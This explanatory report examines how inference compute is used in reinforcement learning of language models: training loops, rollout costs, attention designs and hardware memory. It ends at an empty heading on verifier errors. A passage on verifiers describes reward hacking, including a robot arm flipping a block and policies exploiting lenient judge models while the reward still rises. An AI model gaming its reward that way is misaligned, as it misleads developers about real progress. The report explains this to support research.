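# Inference compute in reinforcement learning for language models: reasoning tokens, verification and generated environments

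## How reinforcement learning on language models uses inference

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or a second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL follows pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of existing text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with the first successful use of RL on problems with checkable solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed report on how it trained its model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

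Much of the compute in RL is used for inference, which means running a model to produce or read tokens without changing its weights. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a $2.6 million training run, attributes 43.8% of the cost to generating attempts, 12.7% to grading them and 43.5% to updating the weights. Total RL compute has also been growing fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites a more than tenfold increase between o1 and its successor, o3.

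### The training loop

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm that most published work now uses or modifies, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One step of it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the training set.
2. For each task, sample a group of rollouts from the policy, which is the model in training. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the reasoning the model writes on the way and any calls it makes to tools. Sampling involves chance, so attempts at the same task differ.
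3. Score every rollout with a verifier, meaning whatever turns a rollout into a number, the reward.
4. Compute each rollout's advantage: how much better it scored than the average of its group.
5. Update the weights, making the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less so.
6. Start again with the changed policy.

For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

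A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5, and since every reward lies exactly 0.5 away from it, the standard deviation is 0.5 too. The advantages come out at +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first rollout had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure, so a rare success pushes harder on the weights than a common one. If all four had succeeded, or all four had failed, every advantage would be zero. Such a group teaches the policy nothing, and the compute that produced it is gone. Xiaomi's system filters these groups out of its training batches.

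Some recipes don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the first example are +0.5 and −0.5. Khatri and colleagues compared three ways of normalising the advantage and found that they performed similarly.

GRPO then gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the weights to raise the average of these products. A clipping rule removes the incentive to push the ratio far outside a narrow band around 1, which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This method doesn't identify which part of a rollout earned the reward, so when a 100,000-token rollout ends in the right answer,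 its mistaken steps get the same positive advantage as its useful ones.

Proximal Policy Optimization, GRPO's predecessor, uses a value model to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* notes that this model is typically about as large as the policy and needs training alongside it. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward by averaging the rewards of a group of sampled outputs, in effect replacing a second trained model with more inference. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 outputs per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long. Xiaomi's run used smaller groups of 16, but on 1,568 tasks at a time, with rollouts averaging roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.

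### Where the inference occurs

Reinforcement learning on language models always requires inference to generate rollouts. The model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it, and every task needs a group of attempts. Generation differs enough from updating weights that Khatri and colleagues use separate sets of processors for each. One set runs software built for fast generation, while the other computes the updates and sends new weights to the first as training proceeds.

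Scoring uses inference only if the verifier is a model. A program that compares an answer with a key runs "instantly and for nearly free", according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. A language model that reads a long attempt, reasons about it and runs a few of its own tests can use much more compute.

Developers also use inference before the loop starts, when they use models to build the tasks. For its coding tasks, Xiaomi had agents write specifications and tests, then had a coding agent attempt each task four times. An auditing agent read all four attempts and looked for cases where its own judgement disagreed with the test score. Xiaomi's cost breakdown covers rollouts, grading and updates but has no separate entry for this preparation, so inference's true share is probably higher than the 56.5% for rollouts and grading combined.

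Pre-training needs little inference because the text already exists, unless the developer adds synthetic data. Wolfe gives the usual estimate of pre-training compute in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*. A model with N parameters needs about 6N arithmetic operations per token, 2N to run the text through the model and 4N to work out how the weights should change. In RL, the policy has to generate the training data, which also go out of date. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* that each update changes the attempts that the next round collects.

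*DeepSeekMath* tested something close to generating one large stock of attempts and training on it repeatedly. One version of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on correct answers sampled from the initial model, while the other trained on correct answers sampled from the policy as it changed. The two performed about equally at first, but the version trained on fresh samples was clearly ahead later, once the policy had moved away from its starting point. This result comes from one small model on mathematics, but it supports planning for inference throughout RL training and suggests that generating all the attempts at the start would be a poor substitute.

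### Tasks, environments and verifiers

In a single-turn task, the policy gives one reply. For example, it reads a competition mathematics problem, reasons in text, and puts its final answer in a box so that a program can find it and compare it with the answer key. In an agentic task, the policy takes many actions, and each can depend on the result of the one before. A standard example is fixing a bug in a software repository, where the policy reads files, edits them, runs the code, reads the error messages and tries again until it submits a patch. The rollout includes the text that the tools return as well as the text that the policy writes, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

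An environment is everything needed to attempt and score such a task: the task itself, the tools, the state that actions can change, and the verifier. For the bug repair, that means a snapshot of the repository, an operating system with the right software, and a set of tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and at companies that build environments, use the term more narrowly, for the tools and their surroundings, and count the instructions and the grader as the task. They also observe that most mathematics problems hardly need an environment, since the model uses no tools.

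Verifiers come in two kinds. A rule-based verifier is a program that applies a fixed check, such as matching the boxed answer or running the tests. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the rollout, often after reasoning of its own. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes how OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write scoring criteria, which a judge model then applies to answers about health. The main reason to use a model-based verifier, despite the extra inference, is that it can do jobs like this, which no short program could.

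Programs and language models make different mistakes when they check answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that programs that compare answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. For example, a crude checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They also found that software tests tend to pass incorrect programs and that language models lean towards accepting answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that in mathematics, model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers but more vulnerable once a policy was training against them.

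That vulnerability is called reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the environment instead of doing the task. Patel and AJ describe an old robotics case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it based on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down instead. With language models, the effect can be harder to notice because the reward developers watch rises just as it would if training were working.

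### Three uses for cheaper inference

Inference has been getting cheaper per token. Epoch AI, a research group, points to smaller models that match earlier large ones and to steady technical improvements in how models generate text and store their context. Newer hardware also has far more shared memory, which matters for long rollouts because a model has to keep a record of earlier tokens while it writes the next. In June 2025, Patel and AJ argued that the extra memory in Nvidia's NVL72 systems would allow more rollouts per problem, longer agentic tasks, larger judge models, and more generation and filtering of synthetic data for RL.

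The thesis, then, is that cheaper inference over long contexts lets RL scale further, through three uses:

- **Attempts.** The policy can write longer rollouts, or more of them for each task.
- **Verification.** Language models can check those rollouts, with more reasoning per check.
- **Environments.** Language models can write new tasks, tools and tests, or play the part of the environment themselves.

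If tokens cost half as much, the same budget buys twice as many. Whether the extra tokens produce a better model is an empirical question, and the answer could differ for each use. Extra attempts at a task the policy already solves every time add nothing, and a judge that consistently misses a certain kind of error may still miss it during a longer check.

The best evidence about attempts would be a pair of training runs with the same starting model, tasks, verifier and total compute, differing only in the length limit or the group size (the number of rollouts per task). Going from 16 rollouts per task to 32 roughly doubles the compute per training step, so the run with smaller groups should get about twice as many steps. The runs also need to be long. Khatri and colleagues changed one design choice at a time across more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, and found that some methods that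 look better with little compute end up worse with a lot. They fit a curve to each run to separate how quickly it improves from its asymptote, the level it approaches as compute grows. Longer rollouts could plausibly help with one and hurt the other.

Verification needs a similar experiment in which only the verifier changes and success is measured independently of it. The training reward is not an independent measure, because a lenient judge raises it even when the policy has not improved. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) does this cleanly by training a four-billion-parameter policy against deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier also scores every rollout, which shows the gap between apparent and real success at each step. To support the thesis about inference in particular, an experiment would also have to show that using more compute for the judge helps, and that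 it helps more than using the same compute for additional rollouts.

*RLVE* (2025) compares training on new environments with continuing the original training, starting from a model that had already been through extensive RL. Training on environments that adjust their difficulty to the policy raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the compute. This is good evidence that the choice of environments can matter more than the amount of compute. It doesn't show whether language models can write environments of that quality. Testing that would require comparing model-written and human-written tasks at equal cost. When a model simulates the environment, the trained policy also has to work in the real one.

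A rise in total compute doesn't show which use of that compute improved the model. In Xiaomi's run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training, and *MiMo-V2.6* plots that rise against cumulative cost. But the developers scaled up the batches, the variety of environments and the grading together, and the weight updates took over two-fifths of the money. Any one of these might account for most of the gain. They might also depend on each other, since long rollouts are of little use without tasks that need them. The model also generally used more tokens on the benchmark as training went on, so some of the improvement may come from longer work at test time.

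In a narrower comparison from the same report, Xiaomi trained its smaller model on code alone, with and without a model that ranks the successful rollouts in each group by quality. Without the ranking, rollouts grew rapidly, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate became hard to improve, whereas with it the pass rate was still rising at step 52. Unlike the headline curve, this comparison links a benefit to model-based grading. But Xiaomi reports the result by training step rather than by compute, so it does not show whether using the grader's tokens for more rollouts would have helped more.

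## What a long attempt costs to generate

Doubling the length of a rollout more than doubles the compute needed to generate it, because a standard language model does more work for each new token as the preceding text grows. The model also has to keep a record of that text in memory throughout. How long a developer can make rollouts therefore depends on the model's architecture and the machines' memory, as well as the price of compute.

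### Reading a prompt and writing tokens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the token's representation by large tables of weights and uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. For attention, the layer computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers, for every token, and a query for the newest one. It compares the query with each earlier key, turns the results into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again.

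Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the tokens of existing text, such as a task description or tool output, in parallel. In decoding, it generates new text one token at a time.

A chip has to fetch weights from memory before it can multiply by them. One fetch serves thousands of tokens during prefill but only one token per sequence during decoding, when the arithmetic takes far less time than the fetch. Developers therefore decode many sequences together in a batch, so that each fetch serves more tokens. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that memory traffic limits the speed of these multiplications on Google's TPU v5e chip when a batch has fewer than about 240 sequences. Above that, arithmetic limits the speed.

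Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. They need bigger batches, because different tokens use different weights and the chips end up fetching nearly all of them. The chip designer Reiner Pope, in a lecture recorded by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Reiner Pope*, 2026), says the batch should be about 300 sequences times the ratio of total to active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. By Pope's rule, it would need a batch of nearly 10,000 sequences. RL can supply that many, at least at the start of a training step. For example, Xiaomi's 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each make about 25,000 sequences.

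Batching doesn't help with attention, though. Every sequence has its own KV cache, so doubling the batch also doubles the cache traffic. How To Scale Your Model calculates that standard attention performs about one arithmetic operation per byte it reads during decoding, on a chip that could do 240 per byte. The worked example runs LLaMA 2-13B, an older model with a large cache, on eight of these chips with 8,192 tokens of context per sequence. Going from one sequence to 240 would raise the theoretical output only from 201 to 964 tokens per second, but the chips would run out of memory at around 16 sequences. With a cache one-fifth the size, 240 sequences would yield 4,529 tokens per second.

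Prices show the same gap between reading and writing. Pope told Patel that providers have charged three to five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, which suggests that memory traffic limits decoding considerably. In RL, a judge that reads a 100,000-token rollout and writes a short verdict should therefore cost much less than the rollout. Prompts can cost even less, because all the rollouts in a group start from the same prompt, so the system can process it once and share the cache. NVIDIA (2026), which makes software for this, lists repeated prompts, slow rollouts and out-of-date weights as three constraints on RL.

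### How the arithmetic grows with length

Take an illustrative model with 40 billion active parameters, 60 layers and an attention width of 8,000, which is the combined length of a token's queries in one layer. At two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, the weights cost 80 billion FLOP per token, however long the context. Attention costs extra for every earlier token. Comparing the query with a key takes 2 × 8,000 operations, adding in the value takes another 2 × 8,000, and all 60 layers do both:

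4 × 8,000 × 60 = 1.92 million FLOP per token, for each token of context

With 10,000 tokens of context, attention uses about a quarter as much compute as the weights. The two are equal at around 42,000 tokens, and at 128,000 attention uses three times as much.

A rollout of T tokens passes through every context length from zero to T, so on average each token has T/2 tokens behind it. Leaving out the prompt, the total is

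80 billion × T + 0.96 million × T²

The table gives this sum for three lengths, in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP.

| Rollout length | Weights | Attention | Total | Relative to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10.2 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 80 | 960 | 1,040 | 1,161 |

The 128,000-token rollout has 12.8 times as many tokens as the 10,000-token one but takes 29 times the arithmetic. Counting arithmetic alone, a developer could generate 29 of the short attempts instead of one long one.

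This sum leaves out memory, which usually matters more. If the model stores full-width keys and values at two bytes per number, its cache takes 1.92 megabytes per token, or 246 GB for a 128,000-token rollout. In most models now, several queries share a key and a value. If eight queries share them, the cache shrinks to 31 GB while the arithmetic stays the same. The model re-reads the cache for every token it writes, so memory traffic over a rollout also includes a term that grows with the square of the rollout's length. The sum also leaves out tool outputs, idle chips and the weight update.

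Pope considers the arithmetic of attention much less important, telling Patel that it becomes noticeable only at around millions of tokens. That can't be true of the illustrative model, but it could be true of one whose attention takes less compute. Pope guesses that a frontier model has about 100 billion active parameters. In such a model, attention would take as much compute as the weights at two million tokens if it used 0.1 million FLOP per token of context, about a nineteenth of the figure above. Pope agrees that memory is the tighter limit.

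### Architectures that make context cheaper

The 29-fold figure assumes that every layer attends to every earlier token. Designers can avoid this in several ways, and most long-context models combine some of them.

A layer with a sliding window attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. If 50 of the illustrative model's 60 layers had a 1,000-token window and the other ten kept full attention, the 128,000-token rollout would take about 16 times the arithmetic of the short one. The cache would shrink to about a sixth of its size, since the windowed layers can discard old entries. But only the ten full-attention layers could then attend directly to anything more than 1,000 tokens back.

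Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token. Each token then takes the same amount of compute, however many came before it, but the summary can't hold every detail, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company MiniMax released in June 2025, was an early large example, with linear attention in seven of every eight layers. The same mix would lower the illustrative ratio to about 15, close to the 12.8 that token counts alone would give.

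Sparse attention keeps the whole cache but reads only part of it in full. In DeepSeek's version, a lightweight component called the indexer scores the earlier entries, and the main attention step uses only the highest-scoring ones. The indexer still scans every earlier entry, so compute continues to rise with context length, though more slowly than with full attention. V4's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, already worked this way.

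*DeepSeek-V4* adds compression, and alternates between two types of layer:

- **Compressed Sparse Attention** merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry. The indexer then picks the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in the Pro model and 512 in the smaller Flash model.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention** merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of these entries.

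Both types also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves recent detail. With a million tokens of context, a layer with full attention would read a million entries for each new token. In V4-Pro, a Compressed Sparse Attention layer scores 250,000 entries and reads 1,024 of them, while a Heavily Compressed Attention layer reads about 7,800.

DeepSeek estimates that, at a context of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOP per token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOP and 7% of the cache. V4-Pro needs less computation even though it uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2. The V4 cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design that shares keys and values but has no sparsity. These figures are calculated from operation counts and cache sizes, not measured speeds. The reduction is smaller in short contexts,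 where the weights account for most of the computation.

Compression might also discard something the model needs, and Pope warned Patel that quality suffers when attention becomes too sparse. On LongBench-V2, a long-document test, the base version of V4-Flash scored 44.7 with well under half the parameters of V3.2, which scored 40.2. This is somewhat reassuring, but DeepSeek also changed the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression.

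### Memory in a rack

In October 2025, the commentator Vladimir Nesov argued that new hardware would soon allow much longer training rollouts. Chips exchange data fastest within a closely linked group, so a large model runs best when its weights and caches fit in one group's memory. Nesov put that memory at about 1 terabyte (TB) in Nvidia's eight-chip servers, 14 to 20 TB in its new 72-chip racks and 50 TB in a pod of Google's TPUv7 chips. Rollouts at the time were mostly 20,000 to 50,000 tokens long, though some models already accepted a million tokens. Nesov thought that such long contexts didn't really work after pre-training alone and that RL might make them work.

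The extra memory helps. LMSYS, a group that publishes work on inference software, ran DeepSeek-R1 on two generations of Nvidia rack with 128,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. Its *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reports 226 tokens per second per GPU on the newer GB300 and 148 on the GB200, a ratio of 1.53. The GB300 has 288 GB of memory to the GB200's 192 GB, so after the weights and some working space it has room for about 40 requests per GPU instead of 24. The newer chip also computes part of attention faster, so memory may not account for the whole gain.

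R1 stores 35,136 bytes of cache per token, so a million-token rollout would need 35 GB. A 1 TB server could hold 28 of these caches if the weights took up no space. A GB300 rack could hold about 360, with LMSYS's allowance for weights and working space.

But the rack also has nine times as many chips to pay for, so a pool about twenty times larger doesn't make a token twenty times cheaper. Cost per token depends more on memory per chip, which rose from about 125 GB to 288 GB, a factor of 2.3. The larger pool mainly helps with very large models, whose weights used to leave little room for caches.

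The memory pool hasn't kept growing at that rate either. *The Rubin Era*, a blog post that draws on Nvidia's figures, gives 20.7 TB for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the same as the 72 chips in the GB300 rack it succeeds. Rubin chips can read all their memory in about 15 milliseconds, by Pope's estimate, and the rack has another 54 TB of slower memory for caches that don't fit.

Nesov was right about the hardware, and the longest rollouts grew. Xiaomi's averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in 2026, and DeepSeek built its V4 training system to handle a million. It's unclear how much of this growth came from the racks. V4's architecture cut the cache to a tenth of its predecessor's, while the GB300 has only 50% more memory than the GB200. Pope told Patel in 2026 that context lengths had stayed around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two because memory traffic made longer ones too expensive, and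 he saw no good way around this. DeepSeek-V4 looks like a counterexample, though Pope acknowledged that sparse attention brings a big improvement.

### Slow rollouts and stale weights

More hardware lets a developer run more rollouts at once, but it does less to shorten the longest one. In LMSYS's test, each user received 23 tokens per second at full load. Multi-token prediction, in which the model predicts a few tokens ahead and checks them in one pass, raised this to 43. Generating 128,000 tokens takes 93 minutes at the slower speed and 50 at the faster. A million tokens would take about six and a half hours even at the faster speed, so a training run that waited for a rollout of that length before every update could make about 110 updates in a month.

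Spreading one sequence over more GPUs speeds up generation only up to a point, because the GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token and each exchange takes some minimum time. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, generation speed grows roughly with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so eight times the bandwidth would only about double the speed.

Rollouts for the same batch also differ greatly in length. When *APRIL* (2025) sampled answers to problems from three datasets, more than half ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few nearly reached the limit (32,768 tokens for one dataset). In synchronous training, the update waits for the whole batch, so most GPUs sit idle until the slowest rollouts finish. *BatchGen* (2026) reports that in a batch of 256 rollouts on 16 GPUs, the last eight or fewer, each already past 40,000 tokens, took between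 30% and 80% of the total rollout time.

Extra GPUs speed up agentic tasks more than single-turn tasks. *ROSE* (2026) reports that adding GPUs cut the rollout time in one agentic workload from 607 to 435 seconds, but that single-turn tasks often gain little because memory bandwidth limits how fast the slowest responses can be generated.

One remedy is to start more rollouts than the update needs and discard whatever is still running once enough have finished. In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) used this method for a training run on software tasks and discarded 60% of the rollouts they started. Besides wasting compute, this can bias training towards short attempts, because long ones are less likely to finish in time. *DeepSeek-V4* points out a similar bias in systems that restart interrupted rollouts from scratch. DeepSeek's system logs every token as the model writes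 it, so an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped.

The more common approach is asynchronous training, in which generation and weight updates run at the same time on separate GPUs. *Li²SAO* (2026) describes a version with in-flight updates:

1. The generating GPUs write rollouts continuously and put finished ones in a buffer.
2. The trainer takes a batch from the buffer and updates the weights.
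3. The generating GPUs pause, keeping the text of unfinished rollouts, and load the new weights.
4. They carry on with each rollout from the point it had reached.

Some systems use partial rollouts without running everything at once, setting unfinished attempts aside at the update and continuing them in a later step. Either way, several versions of the policy may write parts of the same rollout. If a rollout takes 93 minutes and the trainer updates the weights every ten minutes, the weights will change nine times before it ends. *DORA* (2026) proposes instead to run several versions of the policy side by side, so that new weights don't force the system to interrupt or drop an old rollout.

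The drawback of asynchronous training is that the trainer learns from stale data, generated by a policy that has since changed. GRPO's ratio of new to old token probabilities partly corrects for this, and the generator can record the old probabilities during generation. But the correction becomes less reliable as the two versions of the policy diverge, and very stale data can destabilise training. Long rollouts are affected most, since *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that staleness builds up during generation and depends on the length of the response. Finished rollouts become staler still if they have to wait for the trainer.

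Developers set very different limits on how old a rollout can be. For *Motif 3* (2026), the trainer discarded any rollout more than one update old, and waited if it didn't have enough fresh ones. Chen and colleagues allowed rollouts up to 16 updates old in two of their runs. A strict limit keeps the data fresh but makes it hard to use rollouts that take much longer than an update. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise in which the trainer ignores only the tokens that are too old and learns from the rest of the rollout.

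In-flight updates also leave the KV cache out of date, because the old weights produced its keys and values. Recomputing the cache would mean a fresh prefill of every unfinished rollout after each update. To save time, Motif's developers kept the old cache. This is an approximation, because the model then continues from keys and values that its current weights would not have produced.

Asynchronous training reduces waiting, but it can't make up for a generator that is too slow. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, Chen and colleagues gave 192 GPUs to generation and 64 to training, and the trainer still spent 30% of its time waiting. In another run it waited 74% of the time, partly because every rollout in the group succeeded on an average of 55% of the problems, which left the trainer nothing to learn from those problems. A third run allowed 128,000 tokens, and one slow rollout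 took 7,500 seconds. Cheaper or faster inference would directly help runs like these, though easier access to unsolved tasks might have helped the second run just as much.

### Why the weight update grows too

Training on a rollout takes about three times as much compute as generating it, because training requires a backward pass as well as a forward one. For the illustrative model, a 128,000-token rollout takes 26 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate and about 78 × 10¹⁵ to train on. Both include attention, so training compute also grows 29-fold as the rollout's length increases from 10,000 to 128,000 tokens.

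Generation nonetheless tends to take longer than the update. *RollPacker* (2025) found that, for a 14-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens, rollouts took about 70% of each step and updates 21% to 23%. Because the text is already complete, the trainer can process its tokens in parallel, as in prefill, and so uses the chips' arithmetic capacity far better than decoding does.

The update also needs a lot of memory, because the trainer stores intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass. For a 13-billion-parameter model, How To Scale Your Model gives typical sizes of 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimiser's records and around 2,500 GB for activations. Activation memory grows with the number of tokens, so trainers have to split very long rollouts across GPUs or recompute some activations instead of storing them.

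Compressed or sparse attention reduces the work of both generating an attempt and training on it, while multi-token prediction and larger decoding batches speed up only generation. DeepSeek generates V4's rollouts with four-bit weights, which cuts memory traffic, but its trainer converts the weights to eight bits before computing with them.

In *TAILROLL* (2026), one training step with a 16,000-token limit took 3,135 seconds, of which rollouts took 1,946. A faster rollout method cut the rollout time by 34% but the whole step by only 22%. Even instant rollouts would have left 1,189 seconds of other work. With an 8,000-token limit, an entire step took less time than that, 976 seconds. This suggests that the other work grew along with the rollouts, although other settings may also have differed.

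Monetary costs are split in much the same way. Given Xiaomi's cost shares, halving the price of all inference would lower the total bill by about 28%. A developer who used the saving to lengthen rollouts would have to spend part of it on the longer updates they require.

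## What more attempts and better checking can buy in theory

Whether extra attempts or checks are worth the compute depends heavily on how often the policy already succeeds. If it solves a task once in a hundred tries, most small groups of attempts contain no success, and even a fairly accurate verifier can accept more wrong answers than right ones. Both problems shrink as the success rate rises.

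### The chance that a group is useful

GRPO learns from differences within a group. For every rollout there is a direction in which to move the weights that would make that rollout more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards, the update for one task is

√(k(G − k)) / G × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

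where k of the G rollouts succeed. The first factor is 0.5 when half the group succeeds, 0.24 for one success in 16, and zero when all the rewards agree. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, points out that a penalty for drifting from the reference model, if the recipe has one, still moves the weights in that case.

If the policy solves a task with probability p, all n rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 this is about 15% with 16 rollouts and 99.4% with 512. A useful group also needs at least one failure, so its probability is

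1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ

This formula treats very easy and very hard tasks alike, as the table shows.

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 40% |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 15% | 47% | 99.4% |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A developer has to apply the formula task by task, because the average success rate can be misleading. In Xin's sample of 24,998 groups of eight attempts, a small model solved about a quarter of mathematics problems. In about 65% of the groups, all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, compared with about 10% if every problem had been equally hard. The share was higher because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. Bay and Yearick calculate that the share would be 44% for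 groups of eight on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates.

Unanimous groups reduce the average update less than the table might suggest. In recipes that don't divide by the standard deviation, a group of G rollouts gives on average (G − 1)/G of the update from a very large group, or 94% for 16 rollouts. Most groups on a hard task contribute nothing and a few contribute a lot, so larger groups mainly make the update steadier. Dividing by the standard deviation makes group size matter more. In a simplified one-parameter model with this division, Bay and Yearick find that groups of eight give 54% of the large-group update at a success rate of p = 0.05. Reaching 95% takes 69 rollouts at that success rate and 11 at p = 0.5.

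Suppose a developer has enough compute for 512 rollouts on tasks with p = 0.01. Running them all on one task almost guarantees a useful group, while running 16 on each of 32 such tasks produces nearly five useful groups on average. The expected number of successes is about five either way, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer the big group. Large groups make most sense when suitable tasks are scarce. *BroRL* (2025) gives another reason to use them, which is that an update also changes the probability of answers the policy didn't sample, sometimes for the worse, and this side effect shrinks as the group grows. Finding the best group size in practice requires experiments.

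Increasing the group size doesn't help if the policy never succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls such tasks the dead zone, and reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of its hard problems within 16 attempts. The paper's remedy is to give the policy the beginning of a reference solution, which makes the rest of the problem easier.

### When a longer attempt beats several short ones

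Longer rollouts instead raise p itself. The expected number of successes is n × p, so if a longer rollout takes c times as much compute, it has to succeed more than c times as often to produce more successes from the same compute. In the illustrative model of the previous section, a 128,000-token rollout takes 29 times the arithmetic of a 10,000-token one. If the short attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the long one would need to succeed 29% of the time to produce as many successes with the same arithmetic.

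That condition is hard to meet for a problem the policy can sometimes solve quickly. Longer contexts have their clearest theoretical advantage on tasks the policy can't do without them. If a repair requires reading 60,000 tokens of code, for example, a policy with a 10,000-token limit will always fail, so any success with a longer limit is an improvement.

### How little a reward conveys

A reward of 0 or 1 conveys at most one bit, and less if the result is predictable. The exact amount is the entropy of the outcome:

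H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a pass/fail outcome is one bit at a success rate of p = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, because failure is nearly certain. Sixteen rollouts at p = 0.01 therefore provide at most 1.3 bits in total. If each rollout is 100,000 tokens long, that is at most about one bit per 1.2 million tokens.

John Schulman turned this observation into a prediction in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines. The weight update for a rollout is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends only on the policy and the text it generated, so all the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage, a single number. The training run can't gain more information about the task than the advantages contain. For 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, that is at most about 320,000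 bits. Pre-training text, by comparison, typically carries around one bit per token.

If RL absorbs so little information, a small set of trainable weights should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on. In RL on mathematics, the smallest add-on, with three million parameters, performed as well as training all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reached 91% on a set of school-level word problems by training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Both results support the idea that RL on such tasks needs few bits, but the second is harder to interpret because it used a Qwen2.5 model. Schulman avoided that family on the grounds that its pre-training included data that improved its mathematics.

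In Dwarkesh Patel's version of the argument, the information a learner gains from each attempt depends on its success rate, p. Seeing the correct answer provides −log₂ p bits, which is 6.6 bits at p = 0.01, while finding out only whether its own guess was right provides 0.08 bits. RL therefore compares well with learning from correct answers only once the policy succeeds fairly often. On this view, a developer should choose tasks near the policy's current ability, and anything that raises the success rate beforehand, including more pre-training or longer reasoning, makes each rollout more informative.

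RL can work much better than the count of bits would suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, notes that RL sometimes produces strong gains within ten steps. It suggests that nearly all of RL's few bits concern success at the task, while most of pre-training's bits concern details of text that don't matter for the task. The post doesn't measure how many bits are useful, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated. It also acknowledges that RL needs a reasonable initial success rate and couldn't teach a model language from scratch.

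The one-bit limit comes from the reward, which a developer can change. A judge that awards one of ten grades could convey up to 3.3 bits, and a judge that marks each of 20 steps right or wrong could convey up to 20. This is the best information-theoretic case for using inference compute on verification, since the extra bits require no extra rollouts. They help only if the marks are accurate, because a model learns nothing from random grades, even though they have high entropy.

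### What verifier errors cost

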